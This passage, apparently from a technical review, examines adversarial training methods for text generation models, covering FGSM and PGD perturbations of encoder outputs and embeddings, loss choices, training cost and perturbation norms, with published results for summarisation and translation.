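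FGSM finds the worst point in some models. One example from Goodfellow and colleagues is logistic regression, where the loss is curved but always rises with a linear score, so the perturbation that raises the score most also gives the highest loss. Their logistic regression model for telling handwritten threes from sevens had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images. For a neural network, a constant gradient throughout the ball is sufficient for FGSM to find the worst point, according to Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*.

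To measure how close the loss is to linear within the ball, they compute the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the input and the gradient at a random point in the ball. The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear and close to 0 if the gradients are nearly perpendicular. In an image classifier that they trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10, the average cosine was 0.95 after about 20 passes through the data. Until then, PGD's extra steps never raised the loss more than 5% above what FGSM reached.

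Within one more pass, the cosine fell to 0.05. Accuracy under FGSM attacks rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under PGD attacks fell from 40.1% to zero. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network had learned to resist the one point that FGSM tests, and the loss had become so curved that FGSM no longer found the harmful points.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found in *SORA* that a smaller perturbation can do more harm than a larger one, as in the one-coordinate example. They trained an image classifier with FGSM steps of 8/255, and its accuracy stayed high under steps of 6/255 but dropped sharply under steps of 2/255.

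They also propose detecting the problem early by measuring the cosine similarity between the gradient that produced the perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed point. Adversarial training computes both gradients anyway, so the check adds almost no computation. In one training run, the cosine began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. The check compares gradients along the direction of the attack, which may matter because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are significantly less linear in the FGSM direction than in random ones.

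The same check would add little computation at the encoder output, because a training method that updates the encoder through H + δ already computes the second gradient. Without this check, the image results are not a reason to assume that a decoder's loss is nearly linear over the chosen radius. They do show that one step can work well early in training and fail later.

### Projected gradient descent

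Projected gradient descent takes several steps and computes a new gradient after each. With step size α, the L∞ version is

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(H+\delta^{(k)})\big)\Big).$$

The L2 version uses the gradient divided by its length instead of its sign. (The name refers to descent on the negative of the loss. The algorithm climbs.) The projection Π returns δ to the nearest point of the ball if a step has left it. Suppose ε = 0.1 and a step leads to δ = (0.12, −0.05, 0):

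- Under the L∞ bound, the projection cuts each entry back to the range from −0.1 to 0.1, which gives (0.1, −0.05, 0).
- Under the L2 bound, δ has length 0.13, so the projection multiplies every entry by 0.1/0.13, which gives about (0.092, −0.038, 0).

In the one-coordinate example, PGD with α = 0.05 reaches the worst point, δ = 0.05, after one step and stays there because the slope at that point is zero.

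PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the starting point by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final values were close together, although the perturbations were far apart. This suggests that stronger perturbations are hard to find with gradients, but it doesn't rule them out. They also found that larger harmful perturbations were less aligned with the original gradient, and that some pointed against it, so a formula based on one gradient cannot find them.

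Taking several steps therefore helps most when the radius is large or the loss is strongly curved. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments on CIFAR-10, training with one step gave almost the same robustness as training with ten up to ε = 6/255. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reported that FGSM is as effective as PGD in training if it starts from a random point in the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start extends the range only to 9/255. At 10/255, the network had lost all robustness by the end of training. At 16/255, even when they stopped training before this happened, one step from a random start gave 22.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 30.7% for ten steps.

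One possible explanation for the benefit of the random start is that it shortens the perturbations, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. Plain FGSM with its step reduced from 8/255 to 7/255 did about as well as FGSM with a random start, at 45.4% against 45.6%.

Whether PGD benefits from its extra gradients depends on the step size. In their comparison of layers, Slim and colleagues set ε = 0.3 and α = 1, so a single step is longer than the full width of the ball. After each projection, every entry with a nonzero gradient is therefore at −0.3 or 0.3, depending only on the sign of the latest gradient. In the one-coordinate example, PGD with steps this long would jump to 0.1, then to −0.1, where the loss is 0.4 below its starting value, and then back to 0.1.

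A perturbation with every entry at −ε or ε is not necessarily weak. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion moved every entry of their finished PGD perturbations to the nearer of these two values, the networks trained on them were as robust as before. PGD's ten smaller steps had already produced a good combination of signs. Steps that cross the whole ball may miss that combination, although each step still uses a new gradient, whereas FGSM computes only one.

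There is less evidence for text generation. In *Precisely the Point*, Wu and colleagues found one step sufficient for their embedding-level perturbations of BART. They tried two steps only in the decoder, perturbing its word embeddings and several of its layers. The second step improved summaries when they perturbed the word embeddings or lower layers, but had no benefit or made summaries worse when they perturbed higher layers. None of these perturbations was applied to the encoder output, where extra steps take comparatively little compute.

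### Aiming the perturbation at a single fact

The inner step can maximise any differentiable function of the perturbed representation. Wu and colleagues maximised the change in the model's predictions, measured by the KL divergence between the word probabilities with and without the perturbation. This divergence is at its minimum when there is no perturbation, so its gradient there is zero and their algorithm starts from a small random perturbation instead.

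A summary can also be mostly right and contain one wrong name. The full loss L gives such an error no special weight, because it adds up the terms for all tokens. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *FRSUM*, a training method for more faithful summaries from largely the same team, compute the perturbation from a single fact instead. A program extracts the names and numbers from the reference summary and picks one of them at random, the span s. Let $p_s$ be the part of the reference summary before s. The loss of the span is

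$$\ell_s(H) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|s|} \log p(s_t \mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1},\, p_s,\, H).$$

If the reference reads "Hamilton has won nine of the last 11 races" and the span is "nine", then $p_s$ is "Hamilton has won", and only the probability of "nine" counts. Words after the span have no influence on the gradient, because the decoder doesn't see them when it predicts the span. The perturbed encoder output is

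$$\hat{H} = H + \tau\,\frac{\nabla_H\, \ell_s(H)}{\lVert \nabla_H\, \ell_s(H)\rVert} .$$

The paper doesn't specify the norm, but with the Frobenius norm this is the L2 solution with radius τ. The radius grows during training. With e for the current epoch (one pass through the training data) and $e_0$ for the epoch after which the perturbation begins,

$$\tau = \min\big(0.1 \cdot \max(e - e_0,\, 0),\; 0.5\big).$$

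The perturbation is thus zero through epoch $e_0$, has size 0.1 in epoch $e_0+1$, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 in epoch $e_0+5$.

The choice of loss matters because an attack on the whole summary can leave a particular fact untouched or even strengthen it. Suppose H had only two entries, the gradient of the span's loss were (0, 0.3), and the gradient of all other terms were (0.4, −0.6). The full gradient would then be (0.4, −0.3). With an L2 radius of 0.1, the perturbation for the whole summary is (0.08, −0.06), which raises the full loss by 0.05 but lowers the span's loss by 0.018, making the correct name more probable. The perturbation for the span is (0, 0.1), which raises the span's loss by 0.03 and lowers the full loss by the same amount.

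Computing the targeted perturbation takes one backward pass through the decoder. The teacher-forced run already provides the probabilities in $\ell_s$, but the span's contribution can't be recovered from the gradient of L alone, so the program has to compute the span's gradient separately.

With $\hat{H}$ in place of H, the decoder then computes the probability of the correct span and of up to ten other names and numbers from the article. In the example these might include "four" or "27". The training loss penalises the model if the probability of a wrong span exceeds that of the correct one or comes too close to it. The perturbation lowers the probability of the correct span, which makes this penalty harder to avoid.

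Wu and colleagues also trained T5 with this comparison but without the perturbation. The FactCC score was lower, at 24.2 instead of 24.9 on XSum and 74.0 instead of 76.4 on CNN/DM, a set of news articles with summaries of several sentences. SummaC, another measure of factual consistency, was slightly higher on CNN/DM without the perturbation, at 75.0 instead of 74.8. The perturbation seems to help a little, but they didn't compare it with one computed from the whole summary, so the experiment doesn't show whether aiming it at the fact helps.

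## Training the model on perturbed encoder outputs

Once the inner step has produced δ, the outer step changes the model's weights so that the correct text becomes more probable given H + δ. For one training pair and a single FGSM step, the whole procedure is:

```
H     = encoder(x)
L     = loss(decoder(H), y)             clean loss
g     = gradient of L with respect to H
δ     = ε · sign(g)                     a constant from here on
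L_adv = loss(decoder(H + δ), y)         adversarial loss
backpropagate L_adv through the decoder and the encoder
update the weights of both
```

The perturbation δ depends on the weights because the gradient g does, but the program treats δ as a fixed matrix. This makes no difference for a sign step, because δ stays the same unless a gradient entry changes sign, and a tiny change in the weights almost never causes that.

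### What the decoder and the encoder can learn

Let g′ be the gradient of the loss at the perturbed point H + δ. Because δ is constant, a small change in H changes H + δ by the same amount, so g′ is also the gradient that backpropagation passes on to the encoder. For a small ε,

$$g' \approx g + \nabla^2 L\,\delta ,$$

where $\nabla^2 L$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of H. With a sign step, the second term is the gradient of ε‖g‖₁, the damage budget from the previous section. The outer step therefore lowers approximately the sum L + ε‖g‖₁, which is the clean loss plus a penalty on its slope.

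Suppose the encoder output H has one entry, h = 1, and the loss is h². The gradient at h = 1 is 2. With ε = 0.1, FGSM moves h to 1.1, where the gradient is 2.2. To first order, this perturbation increases the loss by 0.1 × 2h. The derivative of that increase with respect to h is 0.2, which equals the difference between the two gradients.

The decoder receives the perturbed matrix as input, together with the correct text. It can learn to rely less on any single entry of H, or to respond less to the directions in which δ usually points.

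The encoder, by contrast, always receives the original text x. It can learn to place H where the decoder's loss is low and flat, but the procedure doesn't train it to produce similar matrices for similar texts. In the footballer example, the model trains on the article about Ram Gupta and on small perturbations of that article's encoder output. It never receives the same article with the name Minh Nguyen, so the two versions' encoder outputs can stay as far apart as they were.

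*Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation* (2018) describes a method that does train the encoder on changed inputs. The encoder processes both a sentence and an altered version of it, and a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell the two encoder outputs apart. Training pushes the encoder towards outputs that the discriminator cannot distinguish. (The word "adversarial" refers there to the contest between the two networks.)

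The encoder can also lower the adversarial loss without any gain in robustness. If it multiplies H by 10 and the decoder divides its key and value weights by 10, every prediction on clean text stays the same. But the gradient with respect to H falls to a tenth, and so does the damage that a perturbation of fixed size ε can do. Goodfellow and colleagues observed this when they perturbed hidden layers in image networks, where units without an upper limit grew very large. T5's encoder ends with a normalisation step, but the step's learned scale still allows such growth. Short fine-tuning with a low learning rate probably limits it. Gupta and colleagues did not report the size of H before and after training.

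A model can also make the loss flat by ignoring H altogether. Slim and colleagues replaced DeepSC's decoder with a classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative, and trained it on perturbed encoder outputs. On SST2, a set of film-review sentences, the classifier gave every sentence the same label. Its accuracy was 49.0%, compared with 83.4% after ordinary training, and the average encoder outputs for positive and negative sentences had become almost identical. A constant answer has a gradient of zero, so no perturbation can harm it. The cause of the collapse is unclear, because the same kind of perturbation hardly lowered the accuracy of the ordinarily trained classifier. In text generation, the corresponding failure would be a decoder that writes fluent text with little connection to the source.

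### AdvSumm's pseudocode and its formula

AdvSumm's pseudocode differs from the formula that Gupta and colleagues give. In the pseudocode, the encoder first produces H. A loop then computes the loss, multiplies its gradient by a step size η, applies a function called "Minimum" with the limit ε, and adds the result to H. After the loop, the program computes the loss again and updates the encoder and decoder together.

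| | Formula and text | Pseudocode, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| Step | ε times the gradient's sign | η times the gradient itself |
| Limit on each entry | moves by exactly ε | at most ε upwards, no limit downwards |
| Number of steps | 1 | 2, because the loop counts from 0 to t = 1 |
| First step for g = (0.3, −0.4, 0), ε = 0.1, η = 1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0) | (0.1, −0.4, 0) |

Taking the minimum with ε only lowers entries above ε, and a correct bound would also raise entries below −ε to −ε. The pseudocode also limits each step separately and never projects the total perturbation back into the ε-ball, so two steps can raise an entry by 2ε.

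The raw gradient causes a further problem when its entries are small. If they are about 0.0001 in size and η is 1, the pseudocode moves each entry of the encoder output by about 0.0001, even when the limit ε is 0.01. The limit then has no effect, and η alone sets the strength of the perturbation. The paper gives no value for η.

The experiments probably used the formula rather than the pseudocode. Gupta and colleagues varied ε as the attack strength, and their scores for ε = 0 are those of ordinary fine-tuning. This fits the formula, which gives no perturbation at ε = 0, whereas the pseudocode would remove only the perturbation's positive entries.

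### Adversarial loss alone or with the clean loss

AdvSumm trains only on the adversarial loss, which is not guaranteed to bound the clean loss when the perturbation comes from a single FGSM step. It would be if the step always found the point in the ball with the highest loss, because δ = 0 is also in the ball. FGSM moves every entry that has a nonzero gradient by the full ε, so the decoder almost never trains on the unperturbed H that it receives at inference. AdvSumm's ROUGE scores were lower than those of ordinary fine-tuning for both models.

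The usual remedy is to train on both losses. Slim and colleagues gave them equal weight:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}L(H) + \tfrac{1}{2}L(H+\delta).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues had used the same weights of one half for images, which they described as an initial guess that worked well enough. In their first experiment, adversarial training lowered the error rate on unperturbed digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

In DeepSC, encoder-output training lowered BLEU on unperturbed sentences from the European Parliament by 0.26, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though Slim and colleagues included the clean loss and weighted it equally with the adversarial loss. Their result can't be compared directly with AdvSumm's because they used a much larger radius (0.3 instead of 0.01) and a different kind of model. Neither group tried more than one loss at the encoder output.

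### Tying perturbed predictions to clean ones

A third option compares the model's perturbed predictions with its own clean predictions instead of the reference text. The measure is the KL divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the vocabulary,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} .$$

The KL divergence between two distributions p and q is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of p and q, so some methods add the divergences in both directions to get a symmetric version, $\mathrm{KL}_S$.

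Suppose the reference word is "gut" and the model assigns 0.6 to "gut" and 0.4 to "schön". A perturbation changes these probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7. The cross-entropy is then −log 0.3 = 1.20, and the symmetric KL divergence (the sum of both directions) is about 0.38. If training restores the original prediction, the KL divergence becomes zero, but the cross-entropy is still 0.51, and minimising it further lowers the probability of "schön". The KL term may therefore suit summaries better, since several wordings are usually acceptable. It cannot be the only loss, because a model that always makes the same prediction would minimise it, so methods combine it with the clean loss.

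Virtual adversarial training uses the KL divergence in one direction, from the clean prediction to the perturbed one. Miyato and colleagues used this method, which requires no labels, on film reviews. Sato, Suzuki and Kiyono applied it to translation in 2019 by perturbing the word embeddings.

The KL divergence can also reduce label leakage. When the inner step computes δ from the correct answer, δ contains information about that answer, which the model can learn to use. In *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021) cite this leakage to explain why KL-based training produced better translations than training on the correct text. In AdvSumm, the signs in δ also depend on the reference summary, so the decoder could in principle learn to use them. Gupta and colleagues did not test for this.

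### AdvGrad and its ablation

The clearest test of the KL term in summarisation comes from AdvSeq, the training method that Wu and colleagues proposed in *Precisely the Point*. Besides word swaps, AdvSeq uses a continuous perturbation called AdvGrad. By default, AdvGrad perturbs the embeddings of both the source tokens and the earlier target tokens that the decoder receives under teacher forcing.

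AdvGrad first adds small random noise to the embeddings. The gradient at this point gives the adversarial perturbation, and also half of the weight update. The loss for the complete update is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[L + \mathrm{KL}_S(p_{\text{noise}},\,p)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}_S(p_{\text{adv}},\,p),$$

where p, $p_{\text{noise}}$ and $p_{\text{adv}}$ are the clean, noisy and adversarially perturbed predictions, and the program sums the KL terms over all target positions. The reference summary enters as a target only through the clean loss L.

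Wu and colleagues compared this loss with several alternatives on XSum, all starting from BART:

| Training | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.88 |
| AdvGrad without KL | 36.89 |
| R3F: random noise with KL | 37.24 |
| AdvGrad without target perturbation | 37.47 |
| AdvGrad without source perturbation | 37.70 |
| AdvGrad | 37.81 |

Without the KL terms, the ROUGE-L gain disappeared. The QuestEval score for factual consistency also fell, from 47.82 to 45.90, almost the same as the 45.89 for ordinary fine-tuning. R3F, an earlier method that uses random noise with a KL term, achieved over a third of the ROUGE-L gain.

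The comparison between AdvGrad with and without KL may involve more than a change in the loss. All five scores for AdvGrad without KL are identical to those reported for FreeLB, an existing adversarial training method that usually takes several inner steps. Removing KL also changes the perturbation, because AdvGrad uses the KL divergence to compute it.

Removing the source perturbation lowered ROUGE-L by only 0.11, while removing the target perturbation lowered it by 0.34. Encoder-output training perturbs only the source side, so AdvGrad's gain is weak evidence for it. The KL result is more relevant, because AdvSumm trains on perturbed representations with plain cross-entropy, which brought no gain in Wu and colleagues' experiments. However, they measured general summary quality, and a method could reduce bias without raising ROUGE.

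### Treating the perturbed state as a wrong answer

All the losses so far train the model to write the same text despite the perturbation. CLAPS, introduced in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Conditional Text Generation* (Lee, Lee and Hwang, 2020), perturbs the decoder's final hidden states and instead trains the model to treat the result as a wrong answer.

Let S be the matrix of these states for the correct text, one row per target token. CLAPS moves it by a distance ε in the direction that lowers the probability of the correct text most, which is the L2 solution from the previous section. Lee and colleagues call the result an imposter. They then convert the encoder output, the correct states and the imposter into one vector each, $z_x$, $z_y$ and $\tilde z_y$, by applying a small network to every row and averaging. With sim for the cosine similarity and τ = 0.1,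 training minimises

$$-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_x,z_y)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_x,z_y)/\tau}+e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_x,\tilde z_y)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_x,z_j)/\tau}} ,$$

where the $z_j$ are vectors of other target texts in the batch. (The paper's formula leaves the correct pair out of the denominator, although contrastive losses normally include it.) Suppose the source vector has a similarity of 0.8 to the correct summary and 0.7 to the imposter, and the other texts are too dissimilar to matter. The loss is then 0.31. If the imposter's similarity falls to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.007.

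Other summaries picked at random are usually easy to tell apart from the correct one, so the model learns little from them. The imposter is a harder example because its states are close to the correct ones. CLAPS also creates "distant targets", which it moves far from the source vector but adjusts so that the model's word predictions change little. It treats these as additional correct answers.

Lee and colleagues picked the most probable word at each position to check what the perturbed states represent. For "An ancient board game has been found in a Chinese Tomb", the imposter was "America's gained vast Africa most well geographical countries, 22". The distant target was the original sentence with only "found" changed to "discovered".

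On XSum, a small T5 model reached a ROUGE-L score of 29.16 after ordinary fine-tuning, 30.74 with imposters alone and 30.59 with both kinds of example. For Romanian-English translation, imposters alone raised BLEU only from 32.43 to 32.55, while both together raised it to 33.96.

CLAPS and encoder-output training are compatible because CLAPS perturbs decoder states, which represent the text being written, while encoder-output training perturbs H, which represents the source. But the imposters in CLAPS show that a perturbation can be small compared with the distance to other texts and still destroy the content. If this happens to H, training on the reference summary trains the decoder to write facts that its input no longer contains, which could encourage the invented details that encoder-output training is meant to prevent.

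### Accounting for the adversary's response

Zuo and colleagues question holding δ constant, because the inner step will produce a different perturbation when the weights change. An update that accounts for this may be better. They treat training as a Stackelberg game, an economic model in which a leading firm chooses first, taking into account how a follower will respond. The weights θ are the leader's choice, and the perturbation δ(θ) is the follower's response.

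For an adversarial loss ℓ(δ, θ), the gradient then has two parts:

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta}}_{\delta\text{ held constant}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \delta}\,\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}}_{\text{the adversary's response}} .$$

Holding the perturbation δ constant during the model update gives a different gradient from differentiating through it. Suppose a model has one weight, w = 2, and its adversarial loss is wδ. The inner step adds 0.1 times the gradient with respect to δ, so δ = 0.1w = 0.2. With δ held constant, the derivative of the loss with respect to w is 0.2. But lowering w also makes the next perturbation smaller. When this dependence is included, the loss is 0.1w² and its derivative is 0.4.

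With a sign step, δ would be 0.1 for every positive w, and both calculations would give 0.1. The second term is therefore zero for FGSM and adds nothing to AdvSumm as defined by its formula. By Danskin's theorem, the term is also zero if δ is the unique worst point in the ball. It matters only when the inner step does not reach the maximum and depends smoothly on the weights.

The method, called SALT, computes the second term by differentiating through the inner steps, which programmers call unrolling. Zuo and colleagues perturbed the source and target embeddings in translation models, used a KL loss and took one inner step. They measured BLEU on ordinary test sentences:

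| Training | English–Vietnamese | German–English | French–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 133,000 | 161,000 | 224,000 | 4.5 million |
| Ordinary | 30.3 | 34.7 | 38.2 | 28.4 |
| Adversarial, correct text as target | 31.0 | 34.8 | 38.8 | – |
| SMART | 31.5 | 35.5 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| SALT | 32.8 | 36.8 | 39.7 | 29.6 |

SMART, an earlier method, combines a KL loss with a limit on how far each update moves the model. SALT scored 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than SMART, with the smallest gain on the largest dataset. These scores measure generalisation, and Zuo and colleagues did not test the translation models against attacks.

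Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a similar idea on images, using perturbations that depend smoothly on the weights, and found it much less effective than the sign step. They suspected that such perturbations were too easy to resist. Zuo and colleagues consider weaker perturbations an advantage in language tasks, where the aim is usually better output on clean text. The choice of perturbation for encoder-output training may therefore depend on whether the goal is robustness or output quality.

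### Training cost

AdvSeq takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and uses 1.7 times as much memory. Wu and colleagues attribute this to one extra backward pass and three extra forward passes per batch. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the extra passes should make training only 2.7 times as long. The search for replacement words and other overhead probably account for the remaining time.

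In *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training*, Takase and Kiyono (2021) timed virtual adversarial training applied to the embeddings. It took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training for a standard Transformer and 3 times as long for a larger one, although it needs only twice as many passes. They estimated that one run with the larger model costs about $1,800 on rented hardware.

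Encoder-output training should add much less computation in summarisation. For a 500-token article and a 25-token summary, suppose a forward pass takes 1 unit of compute through the encoder and 0.2 units through the decoder, as estimated in the previous section. The inner step needs the gradient with respect to H but not the weights, so its backward pass through the decoder takes about as much compute as a forward pass.

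| Part of the training step | Ordinary | Encoder-output, adversarial loss only | Encoder-output, equal mix | Embedding-level, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, forward | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Encoder, backward | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Decoder, forward | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Decoder, backward | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 7.2 |

The equal mix needs only one backward pass through the encoder, because the program can add the clean and adversarial gradients at H before passing them on. By this count, encoder-output training takes 11% to 17% more arithmetic than ordinary fine-tuning. In the measurements by Wu and colleagues and by Takase and Kiyono, the extra time was about 1.3 to 2 times what one would expect from counting passes. If the same holds here, training would take about 15% to 35% longer. The advantage shrinks in translation, where source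 and target have similar lengths. If the encoder and decoder require the same amount of arithmetic, the extra arithmetic is 33% to 50%.

Training on the adversarial loss alone should hardly change memory use. The program can discard the first decoder run's intermediate results after computing g, and g and δ take up only about 1.5 megabytes each for a 500-token article. A symmetric KL loss needs more memory if its gradient flows through both predictions, because the program must then store the intermediate results of both decoder runs.

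Gupta and colleagues state that AdvSumm takes less compute than back-translation, their alternative method, which paraphrases each training article by translating it into German and back. They give no timings, but the estimate supports their claim. Back-translation doubles the number of training steps, and translating the articles takes additional time.

Simple word noise takes less computation than either. Takase and Kiyono tested word dropout, which zeroes each token's embedding with a probability of 10%, and random token replacement. For the larger Transformer, the average BLEU score was 26.88 without noise, 27.34 with virtual adversarial training, 27.52 with word dropout and 27.57 with random replacement. Neither kind of noise slowed training measurably. On a small dataset of 160,000 sentence pairs, adversarial training scored 36.09 and word dropout 35.64 after the same number of updates.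 With twice as many updates, which took about as long as adversarial training, word dropout reached 36.06, and combining it with token replacement gave up to 36.22. Gupta and colleagues did not include either kind of noise in their comparison.

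## Choosing the norm and the size of the perturbation

AdvSumm uses a radius of 0.01, the DeepSC experiments use 0.3, and FRSUM's perturbation grows to 0.5. These numbers cannot be used to rank the methods by strength, because they refer to different norms, matrices of different sizes and encoder outputs of unknown scale.

### What each norm permits

An L∞ bound limits the change to each entry of H separately, while a Frobenius bound limits only the total size of the change, which can therefore concentrate on a few tokens. A third option is to bound the L2 norm of the change to each row. Every token then has the same limit, but the change to a token can still concentrate in a few of its d entries.

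Suppose H has two tokens and two columns, and the gradient of the loss is (0.6, 0.8) for the first token and (0.03, 0.04) for the second. The radii below give all three perturbations the same total L2 size, 0.2:

| Bound | Radius | Change to token 1 | Change to token 2 | Predicted rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.1 per entry | (0.100, 0.100) | (0.100, 0.100) | 0.147 |
| L2 per token | 0.141 per row | (0.085, 0.113) | (0.085, 0.113) | 0.148 |
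| Frobenius | 0.2 in total | (0.120, 0.160) | (0.006, 0.008) | 0.200 |

At equal total size, the Frobenius perturbation gives the largest predicted rise in loss. An L∞ perturbation is stronger at equal ε only because its ball is much larger.

This difference in size complicates the one direct comparison, which Slim and colleagues made at DeepSC's embeddings. They trained one model with FGSM, one with PGD and one with a single L2 step, all with ε = 0.3. For a sequence of 40 tokens with 128 numbers each, the L∞ bound allows a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 0.3 × √5120 ≈ 21.5. The L2 step has a norm of at most 0.3, about 72 times smaller. The model trained with it resisted moderate attacks about as well as the others but sometimes did worse against stronger ones. Slim and colleagues attribute the worse results to the mismatch between L2 training and L∞ testing, but the smaller perturbation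 could explain them equally well.

### The effect of input length

FGSM moves each of the n × d entries by ε, so the total size of its perturbation is

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{nd}.$$

With d = 768 and ε = 0.01, the L2 norm of the perturbation is 0.88 for a ten-token sentence and 6.2 for a 500-token article. Padding doesn't add to the norm, because the decoder ignores it, so its gradient is zero and FGSM leaves it unchanged. Gupta and colleagues cut articles to 512 tokens in one experiment and to 1,024 in another. For articles that reach the limit, the same ε therefore allows a 41% larger perturbation in the second experiment.

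A larger total norm does not necessarily do more damage. The attention weights of a head sum to 1, so if every row of H moves by the same vector u, the weighted average of the values moves by $uW_v$, regardless of the text's length. If a head attends equally to all tokens, a fixed Frobenius bound of 0.5 lets each row move by 0.16 in a 10-token text but only by 0.022 in a 500-token text. The bound therefore becomes stricter with length when the decoder draws on many tokens. When the decoder relies on a single token, the whole perturbation can be applied to that token, and length matters little.

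Slim and colleagues suspect that text length affected their classification results. They adversarially trained one classifier at the channel encoder, the layer that compresses each token's vector to 16 numbers for transmission. When they attacked the embeddings, this classifier's accuracy was 5 to 11 percentage points below that of an ordinary classifier on SST2 and about 31 points below on YELP, a set of reviews. The average text has 15.0 tokens in SST2 and 21.4 in YELP, and they suggest that a fixed ε may give longer texts a proportionally larger perturbation. However, the perturbation's L2 size grows only with the square root of the length, so it would be about 19% larger on YELP. The ordinary classifier also faced the same ε on the same texts, so length alone is a weak explanation for the wider gap on YELP.

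### Published settings on one scale

The formula converts the published radii to total L2 sizes. The last column divides each total by √(nd) to give the typical change per entry. The table assumes full-length inputs of 512 tokens for the summarisation methods and 40 for DeepSC, and the average length of 239 tokens for the film reviews that Miyato and colleagues classified.

| Method | Perturbed matrix | Published bound | n × d | Total L2 size | Typical change per entry |
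|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSumm, BART-large | Encoder output | L∞, 0.01 | 512 × 1,024 | 7.24 | 0.01 |
| AdvSumm, Flan-T5 base | Encoder output | L∞, 0.01 | 512 × 768 | 6.27 | 0.01 |
| DeepSC | Encoder output | L∞, 0.3 | 40 × 128 | 21.5 | 0.3 |
| FRSUM on T5, if the norm covers the matrix | Encoder output | 0.5 | 512 × 768 | 0.5 | 0.0008 |
| FRSUM on T5, if the norm covers one token | Encoder output | 0.5 | 512 × 768 | 11.3 | 0.018 |
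| AdvSeq, BART-large | Embeddings | Frobenius, 0.2 | 512 × 1,024 | 0.2 | 0.0003 |
| Film-review classifier | Embeddings | L2, 5 | 239 × 256 | 5 | 0.02 |

FRSUM appears twice because Wu and colleagues divide the gradient by its norm without specifying what the norm covers. FRSUM's largest perturbation is about 13 times smaller than AdvSumm's on a model of the same width if the norm covers the whole matrix, and 1.8 times larger if it covers each token separately. The norm could also cover a whole batch of articles, in which case each article would receive only a small part of the 0.5.

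Even the converted sizes say little about strength without the scale of H. Let r be the root mean square of the entries of H, so that H has a total size of r√(nd). The relative size of an L∞ perturbation is then

$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_F}{\lVert H\rVert_F} = \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{nd}}{r\sqrt{nd}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{r},$$

and the length cancels. AdvSumm's ε = 0.01 is a 1% change if the typical entry of H is 1, and a 10% change if it is 0.1. Gupta and colleagues don't report r, and they used the same ε for BART and Flan-T5, whose encoder outputs may differ in scale.

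For the film-review classifier, the relative size of the perturbation can be estimated because Miyato and colleagues scaled the embeddings so that each coordinate has a variance of 1. The embeddings of a review of average length then have a combined norm of about √(239 × 256) = 247, and a radius of 5 is about 2% of that.

### AdvSumm's sweep over ε

Gupta and colleagues varied ε for Flan-T5 base, a version of T5 with further training on instructions. They used Multi-Neus, a dataset that groups left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist articles about the same event with a neutral summary. The models were trained with different radii, but all of them summarised unperturbed articles in the test:

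| ε | ROUGE-1 | Positive arousal | Negative arousal | Summed arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.81 | 2.19 | 1.07 | 3.26 |
| 0.001 | 44.38 | 1.82 | 0.93 | 2.75 |
| 0.01 | 41.07 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 14.52 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.45 |

The arousal score is meant to measure slanted wording. It uses a lexicon in which people rated English words for valence (how pleasant the meaning is), arousal (how intense it is) and dominance. The positive score adds up the arousal values of all words in a summary with positive valence, the negative score does the same for words with negative valence, and the summed score adds the two.

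At ε = 0.01, summed arousal, a measure of bias, was 74% lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, and ROUGE-1 was 8% lower. Gupta and colleagues call this value the "sweet spot" and used it in their other experiments. At ε = 0.1, arousal fell a little further, to its lowest level, but ROUGE-1 fell by two thirds.

This can happen because the score is a sum over words. Suppose a 100-word summary contains five charged words with an arousal value of 0.65 each, for a total of 3.25. If the model stops after 25 words, and the charged words are spread evenly, the score falls to about 0.8 without any change in tone. Broken text can score even lower, because repeated function words and meaningless fragments add nothing. Leaving out facts also lowers the score, since even a neutral Multi-Neus account of a church shooting needs words such as "killing".

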